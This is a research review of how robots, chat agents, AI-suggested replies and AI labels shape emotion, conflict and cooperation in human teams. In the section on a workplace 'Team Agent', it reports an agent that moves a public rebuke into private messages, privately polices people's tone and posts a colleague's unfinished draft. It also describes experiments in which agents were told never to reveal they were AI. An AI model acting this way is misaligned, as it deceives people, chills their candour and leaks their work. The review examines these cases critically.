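In *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict* (2015), Jung, Martelaro and Hinds studied 57 teams (114 participants) working on a bomb-defusing task. An actor posing as a teammate either criticised the work or attacked somebody personally. In half of the conditions, the robot tried to repair the damage by commenting on the remark. After a personal attack, its comment made the team more aware of the conflict.

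Later researchers have summarised this finding in opposite ways. Correia and colleagues cite it as showing how a robot can improve teamwork by defusing conflict, while de Rooij and colleagues cite it as a case in which a robot unexpectedly increased conflict. Neither summary quite fits, because greater awareness of a conflict can help or harm a team. A robot that comments on an insult can prolong a conflict that was best forgotten, but it can also prevent the lasting resentment that some insults cause when nobody objects. The robot changed how people saw relations within their team, as well as how they saw the robot, but this result does not establish that they treated one another better or worse.

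An experiment by Connolly and colleagues at Yale, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, recorded how people behaved when someone mistreated a robot. Each participant worked with three small Cozmo robots and an actor posing as another participant to build structures from wooden blocks. When one robot made mistakes, the actor called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and eventually threw it across the table. The robot made a sad face and shut down for ten seconds. In one condition, the other two robots then turned toward it and looked sad, and in the other they did nothing.

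People were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. Some changed how they behaved toward another person, telling the actor to stop or physically getting in the way. But weaker responses, such as touching the robot to check that it was all right, also counted as interventions. In questionnaires, participants who saw the sad robots reported no more empathy for the victim and were no more likely to regard its treatment as abuse.

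People may have taken the robots' sadness as a sign that the actor had broken the group's norms, which would be a form of inference from emotion. But the actor also said aloud that the robots "looked sad for him", so participants had a human comment to react to as well as the robots' display. The effect might also come from the other condition, where the researchers suggest that robots ignoring the abuse may have made doing nothing seem normal. Because every condition included bystander robots, the experiment cannot show whether sadness encouraged people to intervene or indifference discouraged them.

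Of the people who did not intervene, six thought the robots had no feelings or the victim would not break, five felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the actor, and two worried about disrupting the task. An agent's sadness might help people who are unsure whether an objection would be welcome, but it is unlikely to persuade those who think there is no victim.

Research on sympathy for mistreated robots has continued. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) used physiological measurements, questionnaires and written reflections to study how a robot's human likeness affects people's urge to protect it, and *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) analysed responses to robot abuse on YouTube. Both concern how people respond to the mistreated robot, not whether a bystander robot's sadness makes them challenge another person.

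### What a body adds

Everyone at a table hears a robot's remark at the same time, whereas people can put off reading a written message. A robot can also turn toward one person. Traeger and colleagues cite research in which a robot's gaze influenced the roles people took in a conversation, although *The Robot in the Room* (Fu, Abawi and Wermter, 2023) describes the effects of robots' faces and gaze on human collaboration as not well understood.

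A robot can also use its body to express something without taking a turn to speak. *Design and Evaluation of a Peripheral Robotic Conversation Companion* presents Kip1, an expressive object that monitors a conversation from the side. The nearest equivalent in a team chat is an emoji reaction, which people can easily miss.

Robots' bodies do not convey emotion especially clearly. De Rooij and colleagues cite reviews in which people correctly recognised 39 to 71 percent of robots' facial expressions, compared with 56 to 93 percent of human ones. Their own participants reported paying more attention to what Nao said than to its body language (4.45 versus 3.48 out of 5). Words and voice may therefore account for much of a robot's influence. This makes it more plausible that a text agent could have similar effects, though it would lack the voice.

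De Rooij and colleagues describe two experiments that compared robots with screens. In one, people designing a Zen garden were more productive with a remote-controlled robot than with a PowerPoint presentation. In the other, a robot led to more productive and original drawing than a tablet did. Neither experiment compared emotional displays, and a robot differs from a presentation in more ways than having a body.

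In the University of Southern California's *Do we Trust AI Agents to Mediate Conflict?* (2019), an on-screen agent had limited success as a mediator. Teams of three worked on a simulated mission designed to fail and cause conflict, and they paid less attention to the agent's advice once the conflict had begun. The study did not compare the agent with a robot giving the same advice, so it cannot show whether a physical body would have helped.

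How well the robot experiments apply to team chats depends on what the researchers varied. An agent in a chat could post the remarks about mistakes that Traeger and colleagues used, or say "we" as Correia's robot did. It could not reproduce the moods that de Rooij and colleagues tested, because their robot expressed them only through voice, lights and movement.

Even the remarks that can be copied may work differently in writing. Nao spoke during a natural pause, to people who had just finished the same round. In a chat, 30 such remarks would become 30 messages, which some people would read hours later while trying to do something else. Replying also takes more effort when people have to type. When Nao made a joke, the other two players could see and hear one player laugh, which could amuse them too. A written joke might amuse each reader just as much, but their amusement might spread less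 to the others.

Novelty may also have helped the robots. De Rooij and colleagues cite a study in which people who already had experience with Nao were slightly less favourable toward it. A single session cannot show whether a robot's apologies still prompt people to talk after several weeks.

A direct test would have a robot, a loudspeaker and a chat account make the same vulnerable and neutral remarks, each working with different teams. If the vulnerable remarks increased conversation equally in all three, the words would be responsible. A larger increase with the robot than with the loudspeaker would suggest that the body matters, and a larger increase with the loudspeaker than in the chat would suggest that speech does.

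## Experiments with AI teammates and AI labels in online groups

Nao's admissions of error got people talking during a single session, but an agent in a team chat may stay for months. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams who worked with the same AI teammate for five weeks. The agent had no body or voice, so it could influence the students only through text.

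### Five weeks with a supportive or a challenging agent

The students were taking an undergraduate education course in the United States. Each week, a team spent about ten minutes solving a problem in a text chat with an agent called Alex Ivy, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Software monitored the conversation and prompted the agent to contribute, for instance when the team agreed too quickly or somebody fell silent. The agent took about 30 percent of the turns and kept no memory of individual students from one week to the next.

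The researchers randomly assigned nine teams to a challenging version of the agent and eight to a supportive one. The challenging agent asked what-if questions and raised the interests of people the team had overlooked, but it was not allowed to lecture or supply final answers. The supportive agent invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged contributions that others had ignored. It was instructed not to propose solutions or evaluate ideas.

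Software that counts categories of words found large differences in how the two versions wrote:

| The agent's language | Supportive | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone (scale up to about 100) | 83.2 | 49.8 |
| Exclamations (percent of words) | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Tentative language (percent of words) | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Questions (percent of words) | 0.6 | 2.9 |

The main analysis covers sessions one, two, four and five. It leaves out the third, which was affected by a technical fault, and the sixth, which used a much longer task. In all four sessions, students rated the supportive agent as less helpful. The gap (Hedges' *g*) was 1.57 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.48 to 2.66). In spoken reflections after the sessions, some students called the agent an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man".

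Students' views of their own teamwork changed in a different way. After each session, they rated whether members had combined different ideas, built on one another's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive agent began below the others and ended above them (*g* = 1.30, with an interval from 0.25 to 2.35). To test whether chance could explain this, Nixon and colleagues shuffled the two roles among the 17 teams 10,000 times. About 150 of the shuffles produced a pattern as strong (*p* = .015). Positive emotion words in the spoken reflections showed a similar crossover (*p* = .017).

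Both results are less secure than their *p*-values suggest. The researchers noticed the crossover in the same data they used to test it, so they treat the tests as robustness checks rather than confirmation. Answers to the three teamwork questions were also only modestly consistent with one another. The survey also covered team climate and unequal participation, but the paper reports no crossover on either, and it does not report how good the teams' solutions were.

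### Why the supportive agent's teams improved

Emotional contagion is a poor explanation for the crossover. The supportive agent was cheerful from the start, so contagion should have lifted its teams' mood early, yet their reflections began with fewer positive words than the other teams'. Students also returned little of its enthusiasm. Their replies to either version of the agent contained less agreement, less social language and fewer exclamations than their replies to one another. They used more social language with the supportive agent than with the challenging one, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .095).

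The support may have worked slowly. Psychological safety, the shared belief that members can speak up or admit mistakes without being punished, tends to develop as people see others' contributions welcomed. An agent that kept inviting quiet members to speak might have built it over several weeks. If so, participation should have become more equal, but the paper gives no evidence that it did.

Nixon and colleagues suggest an alternative explanation: teams may have bonded while coping with an agent they found unhelpful. Teams that rated the agent as less helpful did improve more on perceived teamwork (*r* = .64). But teams with the supportive agent both rated it as less helpful and improved more, so the two measures would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes suggests that the difference between the agent's roles alone would produce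 a correlation of about .34. Controlling for role would leave a correlation of about .46, which cannot be reliably distinguished from zero in a sample of 17 teams.

An earlier study, *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), also raises the possibility that an AI assistant could draw people together by acting as an outsider. In its survey, 77 percent of participants disagreed that the assistant was part of their team. This makes it plausible that people bonded against the assistant, but doesn't show that they did. In the classroom study, students with the supportive agent used words such as "teammate" more often in their reflections, but this isn't clear evidence against the idea because the word count includes both praise for the agent as a teammate and complaints about it.

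The supportive agent was banned from discussing the task, which could explain both its low helpfulness ratings and the better teamwork in its teams. Within teams, students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more, and their trust in AI before the course did not predict their ratings. Students seem to have judged the agent largely by what it contributed, and the supportive version could contribute little to the solution. That may have left the students to supply ideas and build on them, which the teamwork questions measured. In the other teams, the challenging agent raised many of the alternatives itself.

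A change to the agent's design may have contributed too. After the first session, the researchers loosened the restrictions on both versions because the agent seemed to contribute too little. They argue that the comparison remains fair because both versions changed together. But the change could have helped the more restricted version more, and the supportive teams' low starting point came from the session before the change. Some of the supportive teams' later rise may also have been an ordinary recovery from an unusually bad first week, though that would better explain why they caught up with the other teams than why they overtook them.

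The missing task content is the simplest explanation for these results, and the study gives little reason to attribute them to the cheerful tone. Separating the two would require a cheerful agent that discusses the task and a neutral one that does not. The study also had no teams without an agent, so it cannot show whether either version was better than having no agent. The crossover shows that students' ratings of an agent can be a poor guide to how they think their team is working.

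### Agents hidden among people

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) had 905 people discuss a task for ten minutes in three-member text chats. Groups were either all human or included one or two AI agents. The researchers did not tell participants that AI might be present. The agents used ordinary names, made occasional errors and were instructed never to reveal that they were AI. Supportive agents encouraged people and sought consensus, while contrarian agents questioned assumptions and disagreed.

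Participants could barely tell AI teammates from human ones. They identified 30.8 percent of the AI teammates as AI, but also mistook 27.6 percent of their human teammates for AI.

In groups of two people and one agent, a contrarian agent lowered psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups, while a supportive one made no significant difference. Trained raters who did not know which groups contained an agent scored the discussions 0.59 standard deviations higher with a supportive agent and 0.86 lower with a contrarian one. The raters appear to have scored the agent's messages along with the people's, so a supportive agent could have raised the score by summing up people's ideas, without changing how the people discussed the task.

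The contrarian agent made people feel less safe, but it evidently helped them with the one task that had a right answer. In this task, participants ranked objects by their usefulness for surviving a plane crash in the cold, and the researchers compared their rankings with an expert solution. People who had worked with one contrarian agent improved on their first attempt by about 0.9 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. There was no such gain in writing a film plot or reasoning about an ethical dilemma.

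Emotional wording may account for part of the effect on discussions. Contrarian agents used fewer positive emotion words, and groups whose agents used fewer of them had worse discussions, even after Yan and colleagues adjusted for other features of the agents' language. But the nine language features they measured did not together explain a statistically significant share of the effect (*p* = .054), and most of it remained unexplained. The researchers also randomly assigned whole personas rather than individual words, so the contrarian agents' disagreement may have both worsened the discussions and given the agents fewer occasions to write phrases like "great idea".

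Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, examined one of these tasks more closely, in which 217 students discussed whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or pedestrians. With a supportive agent in the group, students made more claims with both reasons and qualifications, but their final decisions depended mainly on the views they already held. The two papers share several authors, use the same dilemma, and have nearly the same number of participants in the three kinds of group that both include (215 and 217). Jin and colleagues may therefore have analysed some of the same conversations, so their result should not count as an independent replication.

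### When AI suggests a friendlier reply

AI can also change the emotional tone of a conversation without taking part in it. Many messaging services suggest short replies that a person can send with one tap, and these tend to be more cheerful than ordinary conversation. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of these suggested replies on pairs of people, with no AI teammate, in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*.

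In the first experiment, 219 pairs of online workers discussed how their platform should handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly decided whether each person would see replies suggested by Google's software. People sent about 10 percent more messages a minute when they had suggestions, and suggested replies made up 14.3 percent of all messages.

Hohenstein and colleagues used only the differences in suggestion use that came from the random assignment, because friendly people might choose to use more suggestions, which would make a simple comparison of heavy and light users misleading. This method, called instrumental variables, works here if having suggestions affects a partner only through the messages sent, which is plausible because partners did not know who had them. By this measure, people whose partner used more suggested replies rated that partner as more cooperative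 and felt closer to them. These people also wrote more positively, even in messages they typed without help.

By contrast, the more people suspected that their partner was using suggested replies, the less cooperative and more dominant they judged the partner to be, and the less close they felt. Suspected use was only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22). This part of the study was not randomised, so the suspicion may have damaged the relationship, or people may have suspected AI when a partner already seemed cold.

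The experiment did not measure trust directly. According to *Human 2.0?*, a later review, people tend to trust emotionally meaningful messages less if they believe AI was involved, because they see less effort and authenticity in them. The review suggests that people object more to a sender delegating a personal task than to AI itself. This objection would matter less for an agent posting under its own name, since nobody expects a colleague to have spent time on its praise.

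The second experiment varied the emotional tone of the suggestions. In each of 291 pairs, both people saw positive suggestions such as "I like it", negative ones such as "No you are not", Google's usual suggestions, or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were 0.35 standard deviations more negative than those with positive ones. Conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with no suggestions.

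When Hohenstein and colleagues left out the suggested replies and analysed only what people had typed, the differences nearly disappeared. The negative tone had come from the suggested replies people tapped, and there was little sign that it spread to their own words. *Human 2.0?* says the effects persisted after AI-written text was removed, but this is true only of the first experiment. The evidence that a partner's AI-assisted cheerfulness changes how people write is therefore mixed.

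### Comfort from several agents

When someone shares bad news in a group channel, several agents may respond with sympathy. *From Dyads to Groups* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared emotional support from a single agent with support from a group of agents. Participants described two problems from their own lives, one that had made them angry and one that had frightened them. They discussed each problem for at least five rounds with either one or two agents, then rated how much the support had helped. Each conversation included only one person, so the experiment could not show how other people would react to the sympathy.

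On a seven-point scale, people rated support from two agents at 5.39 and support from one at 4.83 (*p* = .006). They also felt more connected to the pair, and this connection statistically accounted for most of the difference in ratings. A single request to the model produced both agents' messages, so the two were less separate than they looked. Much of the benefit may have come from showing the support as a group chat or from giving people more to read.

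The analysis treated 262 ratings from 140 people as independent, although most of them gave two. If each person's two ratings correlated at 0.5, the *p*-value would be about .02, so correcting this flaw alone would leave the result statistically significant.

The later experiments raise a more serious doubt about the advantage of two agents over one. In the second, groups of two, three and four agents did not differ significantly, and the two-agent version scored only 4.91 with much the same instructions as in the first experiment. In the third, an ordinary pair of agents scored 4.82, almost exactly what a single agent had scored in the first. Each experiment recruited different people, and neither of the later ones included a single agent for comparison, but the evidence for the advantage still comes from one experiment in which the pair scored unusually well.

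The third experiment also varied the kind of support:

| Support from two agents | Rated effectiveness (1–7) |
|---|---|
| One comforts, then one advises | 5.01 |
| One advises, then one comforts | 4.90 |
| No assigned roles | 4.82 |
| Both comfort | 4.59 |
| Both advise | 4.30 |

Hu and colleagues present this as support for their prediction that the mix matters, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = .087). They found stronger evidence that people felt less connected when both agents had the same assigned role. A channel where every agent offers the same condolences might therefore feel less supportive than one where an agent also offers to help, but this has not been tested with several people present.

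### Emotion mixed with other changes

Few of these experiments varied only an agent's emotional display. The table lists what each one varied and what else changed as a result.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What else may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon and colleagues | The agent's role | Emotional tone, questions and task content |
| Yan and colleagues | The agent's persona | Emotional tone and how often the agent disagreed |
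| Hohenstein and colleagues, first experiment | Access to suggested replies | Emotional tone and the speed of writing |
| Hohenstein and colleagues, second experiment | The emotional tone of suggestions | How often the suggestions expressed agreement |
| Hu and colleagues | The number of agents and their kind of support | The amount and variety of text |

*What You Say vs What You Do*, an experiment with 45 participants, came closer to isolating the effect of emotion. It varied the wording an AI teammate used to express positive emotions, and found that this could increase people's trust in the agent and improve their mood. The effect depended on the behaviour that accompanied the words, much as reactions to Ethan's smile depended on his previous move. The experiment did not measure how participants treated their human colleagues.

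Other experiments change who an agent appears to be. In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026) gave 11 groups of teachers a voice agent with a British, Indian or African American accent. The accents made no significant difference to survey ratings of the agent's competence, manners or personality. In recordings of three groups, the teachers treated the British-sounding agent more like a tool and the others more like colleagues, but three groups are too few to establish that the accents caused this. A technical fault also left two groups with a silent agent. The study did not test the effects of the agent's emotional displays.

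### An AI label in a game of shared contributions

An AI label is the simplest cue to an agent's identity. It marks a participant as artificial, whether or not that is true. In the experiments with pairs, people often cooperated less when they were told their partner was a machine than when they believed it was human. This effect could be weaker in groups, because people also respond to the other members.

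Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, ran a public goods game. Each group had three people and a simple program, which the researchers labelled as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token contributed produced 1.5 tokens for the group but returned only 0.375 to the contributor. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended the round with 150 tokens, but any one player could do better by keeping their tokens while the others contributed.

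The 236 participants contributed almost the same amount under the two labels. They gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less with the AI label, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. Contributions depended mainly on what the participant and the rest of the group had contributed in the previous round. The label also made no detectable difference to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played afterwards.

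Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens. Their statistical model accounted for repeated choices by the same person but not for group members' influence on one another. If half of the remaining variation lay between groups, the interval for the effect would widen to roughly −5.2 to 4.4 tokens. That would slightly exceed their 5-token limit, but a large effect would still be unlikely.

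The program's behaviour made little difference either. Participants' contributions did not differ significantly between groups in which the program contributed all of its tokens every round and groups in which it contributed none. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what any one member had done. Since the program's behaviour had so little influence, it is not surprising that its label had no effect.

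### An AI label in bargaining

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) found a substantial penalty for being labelled as AI in a different game. The 2,234 participants, all human, played in 776 groups of three. Each player saw the other two labelled as human or AI but did not know their own label. Any differences in treatment therefore came from the labels.

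Each group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value as time passed. Players proposed divisions by moving on a shared grid, and a deal became final once at least two of them had agreed on it for ten seconds. Two players could therefore exclude the third, who would get nothing. The groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

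| Average in groups with both labels | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less. Being left out of deals accounted for 29 percent of the gap, and getting worse terms within deals accounted for the other 71 percent. Even when all three players accepted a deal, those labelled as AI earned about £0.12 less.

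The bias was visible in the opening offers. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, they offered an average of 3.33 points to the one labelled as human and 2.39 to the supposed AI. Players labelled as AI offered similar amounts, 3.23 and 2.58, which makes sense because they did not know their own label. The earnings gap showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds.

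Some groups read that the AI players were independent agents, while others read that people had delegated their decisions to them. Godazgar and colleagues had expected people to treat a delegate better, since a person would receive the money. The gap was £0.160 for independent agents and £0.148 for delegates. This difference was not reliable, but the result was too imprecise to rule out a small benefit from describing the AI as a delegate.

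### Why the label mattered in only one game

Sample size alone cannot explain the conflict. The bargaining experiment was nearly ten times larger, but the public goods experiment was large enough for its results to make a penalty of 18 percent of the endowment very unlikely. The percentages are not directly comparable, though, because one is based on tokens contributed to a fund and the other on shares of a bargain.

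More importantly, players could single out the AI only in the bargaining game, where they could take a point from the supposed AI and keep it or give it to the other human. In the public goods game, a player who contributed 10 fewer tokens reduced every other player's income by 3.75. Two of those other players were people, so a participant who wanted to give less to the machine would have taken twice as much from the humans combined as from the machine.

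Players in the bargaining game could also see what each opponent proposed, so they had a chance to learn that the supposed AI players behaved like anybody else, but the penalty persisted. Seeing how a labelled agent behaves may therefore reduce the penalty less than one might expect, at least over ten short rounds.

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that labels matter less when people see only group totals. They had predicted that the AI label would reduce cooperation, and proposed this explanation after it did not. The bargaining experiment is consistent with the explanation, but the two games also differ in their incentives, their participants and whether a player can be left out. Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the public goods game with every member's contribution visible. If a label penalty appeared, visibility would be enough to produce it. If not, the penalty in the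 bargaining experiment would more likely come from the ability to direct rewards to particular people.

Players could not write to one another in either game, so neither game tested emotional displays. It remains unknown whether an apology or a friendly remark would have led others to offer better terms to players they believed were AI. In studies of pairs, friendly displays helped partners identified as machines less than partners believed to be human, so warmth might not be enough to get supposed AI players the same terms as humans.

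As in the bargaining game, everyone in a team chat can see which messages come from the agent and respond to it specifically, but they are rarely dividing money with it. The label is more likely to matter when the agent acts for one member of the team. If Ines sent an agent to negotiate who would work over the holidays, her colleagues might offer it less than they would offer her, and she could have to work on New Year's Eve as a result.

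## Agents observed in workplace chat and online forums

Most of the experiments with online groups lasted minutes, and even in the five-week classroom study, teams met for only about ten minutes a week. Colleagues who share a channel all day have habits that an agent can disrupt, such as sarcasm or an agreed meaning for a particular emoji. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied people who had an agent in their ordinary team chat, some for five months.

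### A friendly agent in more than 20 teams

The agent, called Team Agent, joined more than 20 teams of researchers, product staff and support engineers at a large technology company. Qadri and colleagues do not name the company, but they all work at Google, and some of them built the agent.

Team Agent had its own account and could read and write in chats, documents and bug trackers. It answered when somebody tagged it and also acted unprompted, such as by scheduling a meeting or suggesting that two people continue an argument elsewhere. Its developers instructed it to be friendly and social so that people would treat it as a teammate rather than a tool. They let it react to messages with emojis because emojis are brief. It could also message people privately, and one of its functions was to coach them on how they communicated. Over the five months, the agent wrote over 11,000 of the more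 than 41,000 conversational turns.

In June and July 2026, three of the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. The researchers chose some people with favourable attitudes and some with unfavourable ones, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common either attitude was.

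### Divided reactions to warmth

Some interviewees strongly disliked the agent's sociability. One had never imagined "it was going to try to be my friend" and pointed out that a human assistant would not cheer "go boss!" or look after an employer's self-esteem. Another disliked its emojis and attempts to be funny, and wanted something impersonal. Praise bothered people who attributed it to sycophancy.

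Others liked the same behaviour. One interviewee, whose team gave the agent a name and female pronouns, trusted it more because its social manner seemed to reflect a deeper understanding of the team. Another said people felt more connected when the agent showed some personality.

A friendly manner is poor evidence that an agent understands its team. Team Agent was friendly by default in every team, including one whose vice president it had tagged in 16 separate engineering bugs because it mistook the executive for someone who fixes them. That team had given the agent a name, and the interviewee was forgiving about its shortcomings, describing them as part of a learning curve. The agent's warmth may have made the team more patient, or the team may have been patient anyway because it enjoyed experimenting.

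People could also value the agent's work without wanting its warmth. One interviewee called the agent a "lifesaver" but did not want it to act human, get excited or give praise. Another hoped for an agent that would "call you on your BS" as a good project manager does, which is hard to combine with constant encouragement.

Some of the hostility to the agent's tone may have come from resentment about how the agent was introduced. The interviewee who had not expected a friend also felt that the agent was "thrust upon us". The interviewee who objected to the emojis couldn't remember anybody on the team agreeing to private messages, although the software sent them only to people on a list that the team controlled. Both interviewees might have disliked a curt agent nearly as much.

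### "It has a feeling"

In one team-wide channel, an engineering lead told Team Agent to "stop talking". The agent then wrote to the lead privately, saying that "as a team member" it would have preferred to hear this offline. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot with the group. The colleague who described the episode to the researchers concluded that the agent "has a feeling".

Team Agent's message doesn't mention any emotion. People read hurt into it because someone who asks not to be criticised in public is usually embarrassed. Team Agent's design could also explain the request. Its developers had told it to act like a teammate and to move awkward exchanges out of group channels, and it did the same with exchanges between other people. Nobody examined the underlying model during the episode, so the message is weak evidence of even a functional emotion and no evidence about whether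 Team Agent felt anything.

It did affect the group, though. The colleague thought the agent had encouraged good behaviour in a way that could improve the team's health. But the lead's complaint had also been useful, because everyone in the channel learned from it that the agent was posting too much. If people start holding back complaints to spare the agent's apparent feelings, the rest of the team will find its faults harder to see.

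Agreeable replies caused a different problem. The interviewee whose team had named the agent described asking it to respond less often. It answered "Sure", but the interviewee had no way to find out whether anything had changed in its memory. People had to watch Team Agent's later behaviour to learn whether it would do what it had agreed to do, and one interviewee reported having to watch its every action.

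### Emojis that looked like answers

The agent's emoji reactions disrupted coordination because, as one interviewee explained, people already used reactions to show that they had noticed a message or that somebody had dealt with it. When the agent reacted in the middle of a conversation, people had to work out what it meant. Another interviewee described a "bystander effect", in which colleagues saw the agent active in a thread, assumed that somebody was handling the request for help, and stopped responding, even though the agent was not helping at all.

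An agent that reacts to requests with the eyes emoji can quickly make it a less reliable sign that someone is working on them. Suppose colleagues put the emoji on 40 requests and are working on 36 of them, so it is right 90 percent of the time. The agent then adds it to 60 more requests that nobody has taken up. For anyone who doesn't check who reacted, the emoji is now right only 36 percent of the time. It makes no difference to the person waiting for help whether the agent's emoji expresses interest, sympathy or nothing in particular.

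The agent also misread other people's emotions. It interrupted lively discussions to offer mediation, and proposed a meeting to colleagues who one interviewee said were "doing fine discussing right here in the chat". Another interviewee pointed out that such an offer creates a small social obligation, because someone then has to decline a meeting that neither colleague wanted.

Similar interventions worked well when the problem was visible in the number of messages, which is much easier to judge than whether someone is enthusiastic or angry. The agent persuaded two people who were monopolising a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread, and an interviewee praised how nicely it had done so.

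### Guarded speech

The agent's private remarks about tone produced the strongest reactions. In one case, the agent took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately objected to its language and mood, which "freaked" the interviewee out. (Qadri and colleagues describe the recipient once as the interviewee and once as a teammate.) Another interviewee now felt a "need to be super positive all the time" in case the agent complained.

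Worries about surface acting usually concern agents, but here the pressure to perform fell on a person. Forced cheerfulness also deprives a team of information. In the late-report example, Joy at least learned from Marek's sour reply that he resented how the work had been shared. If he had expected a private lecture about his tone, he might have posted a thumbs-up instead, and Joy would not have learned of his resentment.

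One interviewee had spent a long time encouraging candid conversation in the team's chat and felt the agent's presence undercut it. Another suspected the team was using the chat less. Some people set up private channels without the agent.

Some of this retreat had causes other than emotional displays. One interviewee's group moved conversations about hiring elsewhere because they did not trust the agent to keep them confidential. They had reason to be cautious, because when somebody in another team said they were looking forward to showing colleagues a poster, Team Agent posted a link to the unfinished draft. An agent that displayed no emotion but had the same access would have raised the same concern.

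The agent's social manner may still have made people more aware of being observed. Qadri and colleagues note that the agent gathered and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did, but unlike those systems, it also commented on jokes. One interviewee compared the agent to "big brother".

If the interviewees are right, Team Agent discouraged conversation, whereas Traeger and colleagues found that their vulnerable robot's teammates talked about twice as much. The robot admitted its own mistakes, while Team Agent privately corrected other people's manners. The robot's admissions would understandably put people at ease and Team Agent's corrections would not, but the settings also differ in many other ways.

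### What 17 interviews can establish

Interviews are good for discovering effects that nobody had thought to measure. A questionnaire about trust and mood could easily have missed the confusion over emojis. Interviews are also fairly likely to pick up any common reaction. If 10 percent of users have had an experience, the chance that at least one of 17 randomly chosen users has had it is 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or about 83 percent. For an experience shared by 5 percent, it is about 58 percent. These interviewees were not a random sample, so the figures are only a rough guide.

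The interviews cannot show how often each reaction occurred or how much the agent's friendliness contributed to it. Every team's agent had the same default persona, and the researchers did not interview comparable teams with a neutral agent or no agent. The reported decline in chat is one person's suspicion about one team. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure changes in candour or message volume.

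Teams probably received the agent at different times, since interviewees had used it for between a week and five months. Researchers could therefore use the company's records to compare how many messages people sent one another before and after it arrived, with teams still waiting for it as a comparison group. This would show whether people messaged each other less, but not whether the remarks about tone were the cause.

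Employees may hesitate to criticise their employer's product, and some of the agent's developers co-wrote the paper. The researchers who ran the interviews had no part in designing the agent and joined only after its deployment. They controlled recruitment and analysis, and the developers saw only anonymised quotations and final conclusions. Many of the comments were harsh, which suggests that these precautions worked reasonably well. The choice of workplace may also bias the results, because people at a technology company are used to trying unfinished software and may tolerate a clumsy agent better than hospital staff would.

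### Mood in a Facebook feed

Team Agent could only have changed people's moods through text, and the Facebook experiment mentioned earlier is the largest test of whether text can do this. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. Software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. For comparison groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in these people's own posts.

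| What people saw | Positive words they wrote | Negative words they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | down 0.10 percentage points | up 0.04 points |
| Fewer negative posts | up 0.06 points | down 0.07 points |

All four changes are in the direction expected from emotional contagion. The largest is a drop of one positive word per thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. Participants wrote about 180 words each during the week, so this is one fewer positive word for every five or six people.

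The experiment is good evidence that the emotional content of text can influence what readers go on to write. It is less clear that their moods changed, because nobody asked them how they felt. People who see fewer cheerful posts may just think a cheerful post of their own would look out of place. The size of the effect is also hard to apply to a team chat, because Facebook removed a few posts from a long feed of other people's news, whereas an agent in a small channel writes directly to the people it might influence.

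Most of the public argument was about consent. Facebook had not asked the participants and relied on the general terms they had accepted when they joined. Cornell University's ethics board had decided it did not need to review the work because Facebook ran the experiment and Hancock, who worked at Cornell, saw only the results. After an outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that the experiment might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. Defenders pointed out that Facebook's software already decided which posts people saw, but people who put up with a filter have not necessarily agreed to an attempt to change their emotions.

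### Praise from bots on Reddit

In a more recent experiment, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave small awards to Reddit users for their posts and comments. Each award came with a private message from either an apparently human account or an openly artificial one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the recipient had won a lottery. The two types of sender and four messages made eight groups, and a ninth group received nothing. The experiment covered 2,442 contributions, about 270 in each group.

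Oda and colleagues did not vary the sender's emotional display. The "emotional" version complimented the recipient's "emotional tone and empathy", and every version ended with "Keep it up!" The comparison between messages that praised people and messages about a lottery comes closest to testing warmth.

Praise from a bot had no detectable effect on how much people wrote over the next 12 hours or how positive they sounded. After a lottery award from a bot, people wrote fewer, shorter and less positive contributions than those who had received no award. These three differences are fragile, because correcting for the eight comparisons between an award and no award raises even the smallest *p*-value from .009 to .072, above the usual threshold of .05. People replied more often to apparently human accounts than to bots, usually to say thank you.

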